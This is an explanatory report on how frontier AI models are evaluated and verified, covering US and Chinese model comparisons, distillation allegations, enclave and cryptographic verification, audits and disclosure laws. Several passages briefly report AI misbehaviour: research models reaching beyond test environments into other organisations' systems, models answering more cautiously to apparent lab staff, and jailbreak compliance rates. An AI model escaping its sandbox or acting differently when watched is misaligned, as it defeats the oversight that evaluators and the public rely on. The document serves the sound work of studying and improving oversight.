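The Chinese models are cheaper. UK AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A firm with a large volume of easy work could reasonably regard DeepSeek as the better model, regardless of benchmark results on harder tasks.

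### What governments publish

President Trump's AI Action Plan instructs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. NIST announced CAISI's first large comparison in September 2025, in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. Someone who wanted to dismiss CAISI as a propaganda office could cite these remarks.

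CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also reported that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

Later CAISI reports include some results that favor Chinese models. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI found the model more cost-efficient than its cheapest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks. In December 2025, CAISI described Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as still behind the leading American models, but its table ranked K2 first of seven models on one mathematics test, with 93.1% to GPT-5's 91.8%. An agency that was simply promoting American products would have had reason to leave out these figures.

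The government's delay in releasing test results is better evidence of bias. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official who led the department's AI diplomacy describes seeing CAISI test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, and then seeing the results "languish internally for months" while the Commerce Department's leadership failed to decide what to do. The account deserves some weight because it comes from an insider and criticises the official's own side, in an article that otherwise argues for damaging China's AI industry. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* attributes the delay to indecision, not to a wish to hide good results for DeepSeek. Whatever the reason, outsiders had no government figures while the argument about R1 was at its height.

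UK AISI had the opposite imbalance. Until 2026 it had published only on American systems, and K3 was the first Chinese model it assessed separately. Published British warnings were therefore about American models and American warnings were about Chinese ones, a pattern that reflects the institutes' remits more than the models themselves.

Businesses have their own interests in the argument. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that excellent open models "should be used", and people who run them often need Nvidia chips. Restrictions on Chinese models would remove cheap competitors to the American laboratories. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that a ban would most hurt British firms that can't afford American prices. It cites an estimate by the venture-capital firm A16Z that about 80% of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

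### Who can test whose models

Anyone with enough computing power can download K3 or GLM-5.2 and test it without asking Moonshot or Z.ai. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI ran the model on its own servers and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to check that it had set the model up properly. On mathematics tests, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. Another laboratory could repeat all of this without Z.ai knowing.

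Testing the American models in this comparison requires the developers' cooperation. CAISI used cloud services to test versions of the Anthropic and OpenAI models that had safeguards disabled and aren't available to the public. A Chinese institute would need the same versions to repeat the tests, and it's hard to imagine Anthropic or the US government agreeing to that. Political decisions can interrupt even ordinary access. US export controls reportedly cut short Fable 5's run on the Remote Labor Index.

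Open access doesn't guarantee that testers will get a model's best performance. UK AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. Its figures of four to seven months are therefore probably slightly too high. By contrast, a developer that supplies a closed model to a government can advise the testers on settings, as OpenAI did for METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

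### Accusations of copying

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). The White House also alleged that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief disputed this (Stan, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

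China rejected the July accusation and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). In October, 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026) called the distillation charges groundless in a story about the 3% gap. Chinese officials offered a different defence in talks in July, describing distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

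Neither government's statements are strong evidence. Beijing would probably have denied the charge whether or not it was true, and Washington had reasons to make it even on weak evidence. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several researchers complained the White House had offered no evidence. Moonshot's training data and Anthropic's records of who sent millions of prompts would be much more informative, but outsiders can't see either.

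The dates somewhat limit what the July accusation could explain. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card on 9 June, and K3 came out just over five weeks later. A model of K3's size takes a long time to train, so Fable 5's outputs could probably have affected only the last stages. Moonshot might still have learned from earlier American models.

K3's origin hardly matters for judging what it can do, because a program it writes works or fails regardless of where K3 learned to write it. By making the accusation, officials even concede that K3 has some ability, since they would have had no need to explain away a poor model.

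A model's origin matters more for predicting its results on untested tasks. A model that learned from another's answers may be strong on the kinds of work those answers covered and weak elsewhere. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor showing on exploits. For example, Anthropic's filter on Fable 5's cybersecurity answers could have left little expert hacking to copy. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and lighter training in cybersecurity would produce the same scores.

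The origin of Chinese models' capabilities also affects forecasts. If copying is the main source of China's progress, Chinese models should stay behind the ones they copy, and the gap should widen when American companies block copying. Reuters quotes an unnamed American official who holds that distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. If American companies tighten access and future Chinese models lag by as many months as before, the official's explanation will look much weaker.

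### Making a cross-border test credible

The joint test of K3 was more credible than an American test alone would have been, because UK AISI had spent years publishing unflattering results about American models. Chatham House argues that technical credibility like UK AISI's will matter more than competition in governing these systems. But Britain is a close American ally, and readers in Beijing may think the two governments share the same interest. The former official at Just Security wants allied governments to run such tests permanently, partly to make the results harder for China to dismiss as protectionism. Still, a country will find it hard to trust tests that exist to support restrictions on its products.

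Wider cooperation could build on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which the United States, Britain and eight other governments share testing methods. The network met in Seoul in July, according to UK AISI. China would find a result more convincing if a country outside both camps had repeated it. Repeating the tests on K3, the Chinese model, would be straightforward because ExploitBench and K3's weights are public. Before a third country could repeat the tests on the American models, the institutes would have to name the models, and the developers would have to provide the same versions with safeguards off. Hardware that proves which model ran could reduce the trust this requires.

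Choosing the tasks is harder, because developers can train on public tasks and rivals can't inspect secret ones. Each side could write half of a new test, keep it sealed until every model's version is fixed, and then publish all of it with the transcripts. The governments should also commit to a publication date before anyone sees the scores, so that no ministry can hold them back as Washington did with R1.

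A faithful replication wouldn't reproduce the scores exactly. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score differed by three points between two reports that CAISI worked on in the same month. If a third country's results differed by that much, they wouldn't close the 44-point gap between K3 and the best American models, but they might close the 6-point gap between K3 and Opus 4.8.

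## Technical tools for verifying a test

Both sides of a test on a closed model have something to protect. The evaluator wants to keep the questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train on them, and the developer wants to keep the weights secret. Anyone who relies on the result has to believe three things:

1. The questions stayed secret.
2. The model named in the report produced the answers.
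3. That model is the one the public gets.

All three currently depend mostly on contracts and promises. For example, Gray Swan's private test items pass through the developers' servers, and Meta earned its high Arena score with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it did not release. Cryptography and special hardware can replace some of this trust, though no single tool yet proves all three.

### Testing a model inside an enclave

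Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a test in which the evaluator never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions. Both go into a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. The procedure works like this:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
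2. One side rents a machine and starts the enclave. The chip creates a temporary key, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. The side that rented the machine can switch the enclave off, but otherwise has no more control than the other side.
3. As the software loads, each layer measures the next by computing its hash, a short string that changes if even one character of the software changes.
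4. The chip signs a report of these hashes, called an attestation. Each side compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to. It also supplies a random number that has to appear in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
5. The developer sends in the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator sends in the questions and its own code.
6. Each side reads the other's code, and nothing runs until both approve. A side can black out trade secrets, but the hidden parts may only call functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
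7. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand.

In the trial, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google model, ran on one Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested the model with questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. AVERI's staff judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute also tested the model with its own private questions.

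In a 2024 trial, the software group OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the British institute to run GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset. GPT-2's weights had been public for years, so that trial tested the technical setup without putting a valuable model at risk. In the Gemini trial, each side had something to lose. However, Trask and colleagues publish no scores, so their trial is evidence that such a test can run, but readers can't use it to judge how safe Gemini is.

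The Gemini test had three acknowledged limits. First, some of the Google code that runs Gemini was too hard to replace with open-source parts, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of it. Second, the enclave's operating system has open source code, but building it requires private signing keys, so outsiders can't rebuild an identical copy and check its hash. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

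These limits matter more in this trial because Google both operated the cloud and owned the model. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud operator and the chip maker don't collude against them, so AVERI had to trust Google for part of the proof that its questions were secret from Google. This is still much safer than sending the questions to Google's ordinary interface, where they could leak through a forgotten log. It would protect the questions less well if Google were determined to cheat, though using another company's cloud would help.

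Nothing in the trial's procedure checked that the tested weights were the ones in the product Google sells. The measurements covered the software, and Google supplied the weights afterwards, so AVERI had to trust Google that they were the same. A developer facing a test of harmful answers could load a more cautious version of the model.

One remedy would be for the enclave to include a hash of the weights in its signed report. Customers could then check for the same hash if the developer also served them from enclaves. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested a small Llama model on one H100 and found that the enclave cut the text produced per second by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. A large model needs many linked chips, a setup that Trask and colleagues leave for future work. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, says the method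 depends on particular Nvidia chips and does not extend to Google's or Amazon's own chips.

### Publishing a hash now and the file later

Hashes are also useful without an enclave. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The word "hello" gives a hash beginning 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash, or to recover an unpredictable file from its hash.

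Suppose a developer plans to run 20 benchmarks on its next model. It writes the list, settings and pass marks in a file and publishes the file's hash on 1 March. In June it publishes the results and the file. Anyone can then compute the file's hash and compare it with the one from March. If the developer had dropped three benchmarks from the list, the hashes would differ. A hash can also establish the date of a secret finding, such as the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI have not published.

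A hash alone may not hide a short secret. If the file held only a whole-number score from 0 to 100, an outsider could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched. The usual solution is to add a long random string to the file before hashing it, then reveal the string with the rest.

A hash doesn't show whether its author also hashed other files. Six yes-or-no questions have 64 possible sets of answers, so a forecaster could publish a hash of each set under a different name and later reveal only the one that turned out to be correct. A developer could similarly hash ten test plans and reveal only the one that turned out best. A public register would make this harder if each developer had a single numbered series of hashes and had to reveal every hashed file by a fixed date. Readers could then treat an unrevealed file like a missing score on a well-known benchmark.

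A simpler way to cheat is to run the tests first and write the "plan" afterwards. A hash can show that the plan existed by a certain date, but not when the tests were run, so the plan is most convincing if its hash appears before the model exists or before the evaluator releases the questions.

### Proving a score without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to benchmark scores. A developer commits to its model's weights, runs the model on public questions, and publishes a proof that those hidden weights produced the stated score. Readers can check the proof without running the model.

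Checking can be far cheaper than repeating the work. Language models spend most of their effort multiplying large grids of numbers. Suppose someone says that grid A times grid B equals grid C, and each grid has 1,000 rows and columns. The standard way of redoing the multiplication takes a billion small multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column *r* of zeros and ones and test whether

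A × (B × *r*) = C × *r*

which takes only about three million. If C is wrong, this test exposes the error at least half the time. Twenty tests with different random columns leave less than one chance in a million of missing it. Zero-knowledge systems build on similar random checks, but apply them to numbers that stay hidden.

Proofs have become much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each reply came from it. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes another system and compares it with FlashProve. Song gives a figure for zkLLM, an earlier system.

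| System | Largest model | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for one inference | Yes |
| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen models, about 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, costing 6.4 cents | No |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |

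Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its weights for any one token, so the work is lighter than its size suggests. Its weights are public, so Anthropic's demonstration did not involve a closed model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much work as running the model normally.

FlashProve is fast enough to verify an exam. By default, it proves only the next token after the text it receives, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. At its reported speed, 500 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about 77 minutes on one chip. But the AI Security Institute allows a model up to 100 million tokens for one attempt on its simulated company network. Proving that many would take more than ten days, even if FlashProve could handle texts that long.

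FlashProve and Sable both produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary models give slightly different results on different hardware. For one Qwen model, the most likely next token is the same in Sable's version and the original 86.3% of the time. Unless the developer sells the whole-number version, the proof covers a similar model rather than the product itself. This may matter little for a benchmark score, since Sable's versions of two other Qwen models scored within two points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

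Sable isn't suitable for closed models as it stands, because its proofs leak information and about 20,000 of them would expose the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) offers a much faster method, in which the provider records its whole calculation and reveals randomly chosen parts. Recording it took 5.8 milliseconds for a model on which zkLLM needed 388 seconds. But the revealed parts include some of the weights.

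Song's own system is meant to combine spot checks with secrecy, and it works on the model that providers actually serve. The largest model for which it has produced a full-strength proof has 0.6 billion weights, and proving a reply took about 100 times as long as writing it. Song therefore suggests proving a random 1% of replies. If a provider answered 5% of requests with a cheaper model, and a proof always exposed the switch, 59 proofs from about 5,900 replies would give a 95% chance of catching it. At the default settings, the check might still miss a provider that skipped almost half the computation on every reply.

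A proof of this kind could show that the tested model is the one in the product, because the developer would use the same public commitment for both. It can't keep the questions secret, since the developer runs the model and sees them. The proof would also be valid for an inflated score from a model that had memorised the answers.

### Detecting a switch from the replies

Without proofs, outsiders can only check the replies for signs that a service has switched models. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared two sets of replies to the same prompts, one from a service and one from the model it claimed to offer. If replies differ more between the sets than within them, by more than chance would explain, the service is probably not running the model as claimed. With ten replies per prompt, the test caught altered models 77.4% of the time in the median case. It flagged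 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models.

Small changes are much harder to catch. Providers can save money by storing a model's weights less precisely, which barely affects its answers. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell such compressed models from the originals, but the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The equality test also failed when only a fifth of the replies came from the compressed version. A provider that recognises a well-known benchmark can also send just those questions to the real model.

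*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for detecting when a provider substitutes another model for only some replies. The test counts replies that would be very unusual for the claimed model, after allowing for honest differences in settings. The table shows how often it detected a provider that substituted 10% of 200 replies.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short replies | Ordinary replies |
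|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | A smaller Gemma 4 | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | The previous version, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | The previous version, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

*API-TAIL* tried the equality test on short replies under the same rules, and it detected none of the switches. Honest services set off false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. But the method needs a copy of the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to check a closed model.

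Fingerprinting sends carefully chosen prompts to a service and compares the replies with those of known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used it to check 24 services from unofficial resellers, most of them offering closed models, and 11 failed. Two services sold as GPT-5 looked more like a small open model. In a trial where the researchers knew which model was running, fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of model substitutions. With a 3% false alarm rate, it would on average wrongly flag fewer than one of the 24 services if every reseller were honest. However, the substitutions in the trial copied ones the researchers had already seen, so the method may miss more of other kinds.

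A reseller's model can pass the fingerprint test and still perform worse than the official version. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions was 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers limited the model's reasoning to save money.

Outsiders can also watch one service for changes over time. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where the model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words, even with the randomness setting at its minimum. A tiny change to the model breaks this tie. Suppose each of five such prompts gives either word half the time. If someone later sends each prompt three times, the chance that an unchanged model gives the same word all three times for every prompt is about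 0.1%, so that outcome would be strong evidence of a change.

The method can detect very small changes. In tests on small open models, Chauvin and colleagues gave each model a score for how much it seemed to have changed. After a single step of extra training, the altered model scored higher than an unaltered one 87% of the time. They then monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, one of which matched a public announcement.

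Testers can't tell from an alarm whether the provider changed the model, the system prompt or the hardware. They also need to see the first word the model produces, which they can't do if the provider hides the model's reasoning, as developers of leading closed models often do.

Evaluators with early access could check whether the model they tested matches the released one by saving its replies and comparing them with the public model's after launch. If they tested a version with its safeguards off, they would also need sample replies from the version with safeguards on, because safeguards change how a model answers some prompts.

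### Verification between rival states

All the tools so far check a model that somebody has submitted for testing. In an agreement between the United States and China, each side would also worry about models that the other had never declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four questions:

- Did a declared model come from the data, code and computing that its developer reported?
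- Does the model pass the required tests?
- Are the known data centres doing any large jobs that nobody has declared?
- Are there any hidden data centres?

"Verifying International Agreements on AI" proposes six layers of verification. The first uses security features built into AI chips, including enclaves. Two more use equipment attached from outside, one to read the data passing between chips and the other to measure things such as electricity use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

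Suppose a data centre draws enough power to run 10,000 chips, but its declared jobs account for only 7,000. An enclave would not reveal the gap, because the undeclared jobs could run on chips outside it. With a power meter, inspectors could at least see the gap and ask what the other 3,000 chips were doing.

Several layers of verification also help when neither state trusts the other's suppliers. China has little reason to accept an attestation from an American chip as final proof, but both sides could inspect the design of a simple sensor. If three layers each miss a violation 40% of the time and fail independently, all three miss it only 6.4% of the time. The benefit shrinks if one act of sabotage can defeat several layers at once.

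Baker and colleagues base their analysis on published research and 18 expert interviews. Many of the devices they describe don't exist yet, and they expect states to be able to get around the hardware layers until engineers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, though how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The scheme covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and it could expose trade secrets or concentrate power if states design it badly.

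### Comparing and combining the tools

| Tool | What it can prove | Who or what people still have to trust | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with attestation | The questions stayed secret; also which weights ran, if the report includes their hash | The chip maker, the cloud operator and any code nobody inspected | Trials with one small closed model |
| Hash commitment | A file existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since | The author, not to have hidden other versions | Ready to use |
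| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed model produced an answer | The proof software, and the developer to use the same commitment for the product | Prototypes that handle short texts |
| Statistical test | A service probably differs from the model it claims to offer, or from its own past behaviour | The provider, not to recognise the test | In use, but unreliable for many small or partial switches |
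| Layered verification between states | Large AI projects match what states have declared | That no state can defeat every layer at once | Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start soon; much of the hardware needs research |

A developer and an evaluator could combine several of these tools to cover all three claims. Before the test, the developer would publish a hash of the weights, and the evaluator would publish a hash of the questions. The enclave would check both files against those hashes and include the hashes in its signed report with the score. After release, the developer would serve the model from enclaves that reported the same weights hash, which customers could check at any time.

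This would be inconvenient for a company that often updates its models, because even a trivial change to the weights would produce a new hash. But customers could see at once that a published score belonged to an earlier version.

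## Audits, disclosure laws and insiders

A hash or an enclave can prove which file a developer tested, but it can't reveal unreported tests or models that only the developer's staff use. To learn about those, the public needs someone who can read the company's records or question its employees.

In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science* in August 2026, Holz notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that research models had reached beyond their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but objects that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened.

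### How an audit differs from a test

An audit checks what a company says and does against a standard, whereas a test measures something about a model. The auditor also states how sure they are of the conclusion. Suppose a company's policy promises a biological-weapons test on every new model before staff start using it. A tester would give the model biology questions, while an auditor would ask when staff first used the model, which version took the test, who approved the result and whether anyone left a bad score out of the report.

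The LessWrong post *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* argues that these jobs call for different skills. It predicts that companies will supply most of the facts in a risk assessment, so the auditor's main task is to judge evidence that other people produced. A firm that is good at breaking into networks may not be especially good at judging such evidence.

An audit also needs a claim precise enough to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk and there are no settled methods for measuring it. Brundage and colleagues, whose January 2026 proposal for AI audits is the most detailed, concede that companies' claims about their safeguards are often vague. The objection is weaker for capability claims. A score of 41.3% on the Remote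 Labor Index is a specific claim, and an auditor with the full logs could check how many projects the model attempted, at which settings, and whether Anthropic had tried other settings first.

Even an accurate audit can mislead if its scope is too narrow. An auditor might clear a company's main product while staff use a riskier model internally, or the company might loosen a filter the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, and want certificates to lapse when a model or its settings change materially.

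### Four levels of assurance

Their proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The costs are very rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can use | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Abilities that take sophisticated elicitation, and anything the company conceals |
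| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal values, samples of test logs, computing records and interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All the models' weights, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Compromised monitoring equipment, or collusion between several parties |
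| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Evasion techniques that no expert has thought of |

For someone reading the table of results published at a model's launch, the important step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of its internal tests and check that the audited model matches the one on sale. Brundage and colleagues expect this to expose cherry-picked results, the main problem that readers of system cards can't detect.

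"Frontier AI Auditing", published in January 2026, recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) for all developers near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing, though both might be possible during 2027 if investment began soon.

METR's review of a 2025 Anthropic report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work has been described as one of the first AAL-1 audits. METR read an unredacted version of a related document and could tell the public whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. Readers therefore knew that someone outside Anthropic had seen the evidence hidden from them.

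Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors may. In Dye's model, developers with bad scores have an incentive to stay silent because they can pass for developers that never ran the test. Assuming the worst would weaken that incentive.

### Cost, secrecy and a shortage of auditors

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest companies. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and the leading developers have many times that revenue. A small firm might cancel a product to avoid the expense, which is a good reason to exempt small firms or require less of them.

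Secrecy is harder to deal with because auditors may see weights, training methods and security plans. Export controls may stop foreign staff from seeing some of this material. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing from company mergers, where a "clean team" reads confidential files in an isolated room and takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. The board and sometimes a regulator would get the full audit report, and the public would get a summary with the auditor's statement that it is fair.

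Qualified people are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred worked full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team must have a counterpart for every role on the development team, since nobody can audit a job they don't understand.

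Chiodo also says auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. But auditors find it harder to criticise staff the more time they spend with them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted in the same article, calls embedding auditors in a company "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Rotating the auditors would help, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

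A model might treat an embedded auditor differently from a customer. Krywko reports that Transluce varied the user's apparent identity while keeping the tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to be employees of AI laboratories. An auditor working from a staff account could therefore see slightly more cautious behaviour than a customer does.

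### Who pays the auditor

An auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed after auditors failed to stop accounting fraud. Banning payments that depend on the result doesn't solve this, because the auditor may still hope to be hired again.

The best evidence that it matters who pays auditors comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some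 of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Judging an AI company's risks is also much less clear-cut than measuring pollution.

Money for AI audits could come from insurers, customers, a regulator's fund or a levy on the industry. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one of these, but want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Insurers look promising because they lose money if an audit misses a serious risk, though some are trying to exclude AI-related harm from their policies altogether.

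*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and classes 68% of them as internal. A few philanthropic, corporate and government sources pay for much of the outside work, and sometimes the developer itself contributes. Donors can also create suspicion. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money and effort into AI risk.

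### What companies do with adverse findings

An accurate finding may change nothing at the company. In Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Casper, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for public evidence that companies act on what outsiders find. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed down the findings:

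1. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.
2. Of these, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own safety frameworks.
3. The researchers had set criteria for significant risk in advance, and 179 findings met them.
4. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate company response on the public record.

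A company counted as having responded only if it documented a specific remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly attributed it. A general promise to improve safety didn't count, and neither would a repair the company made without telling anyone.

The 86% therefore measures what companies visibly did, and they may have fixed a much larger share of the problems than the public record shows. That record would show a response to 14% of findings if companies had fixed 70% of the problems and publicly credited the finding in a fifth of those cases, or if they had fixed only 14% and credited the finding every time. Silent repairs do happen. Brundage and colleagues cite problems that the British and American institutes found before release and that developers then fixed. Casper is also one of the people behind the audit proposal, so the two works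 aren't fully independent arguments for stronger oversight.

Without that record, someone who reads that a model failed a safety test last year can't tell whether the current version still has the fault, and the evaluator may no longer have the access needed to check. Governments left more of a record, though still a small one. The researchers documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

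The Belfer Center study also compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that AI needs formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up like those in other sectors. Under American transport law, for example, the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to give a formal written reply to a safety recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board. A similar deadline would require AI companies to respond to evaluators, though they could still disagree with them.

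Some industries adopted strict outside checks only after a disaster. After a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, the United States began requiring drugs to be approved before sale. Strict checks can also weaken, as they did when regulators let Boeing certify too much of its own work on the 737 MAX.

### What the law makes public

Most current AI law relies on disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the rules in California and New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the first American state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers.

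| Law | Starts | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Duties similar to those in the other two states, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
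| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Publish a summary of training data and keep technical documents for regulators; for the most powerful models, also test them and manage their risks |

A company's safety framework contains its rules rather than its results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that every policy it studied in 2024 set capability thresholds and committed the developer to test for them. These thresholds covered, for example, help with biological weapons and the automation of AI research. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the newer frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

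For each new "frontier model", SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, so on Anthropic's own figures those models fall outside this rule. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a company could use this gap to disclose less.

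The public learns little from any of this about how well models do ordinary tasks. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but not an inflated claim that a model can keep a firm's accounts. General laws against deceiving customers and investors may cover such a claim, though somebody would have to prove the deception. SB 53 also doesn't require a developer to list every benchmark it ran or say how many attempts failed.

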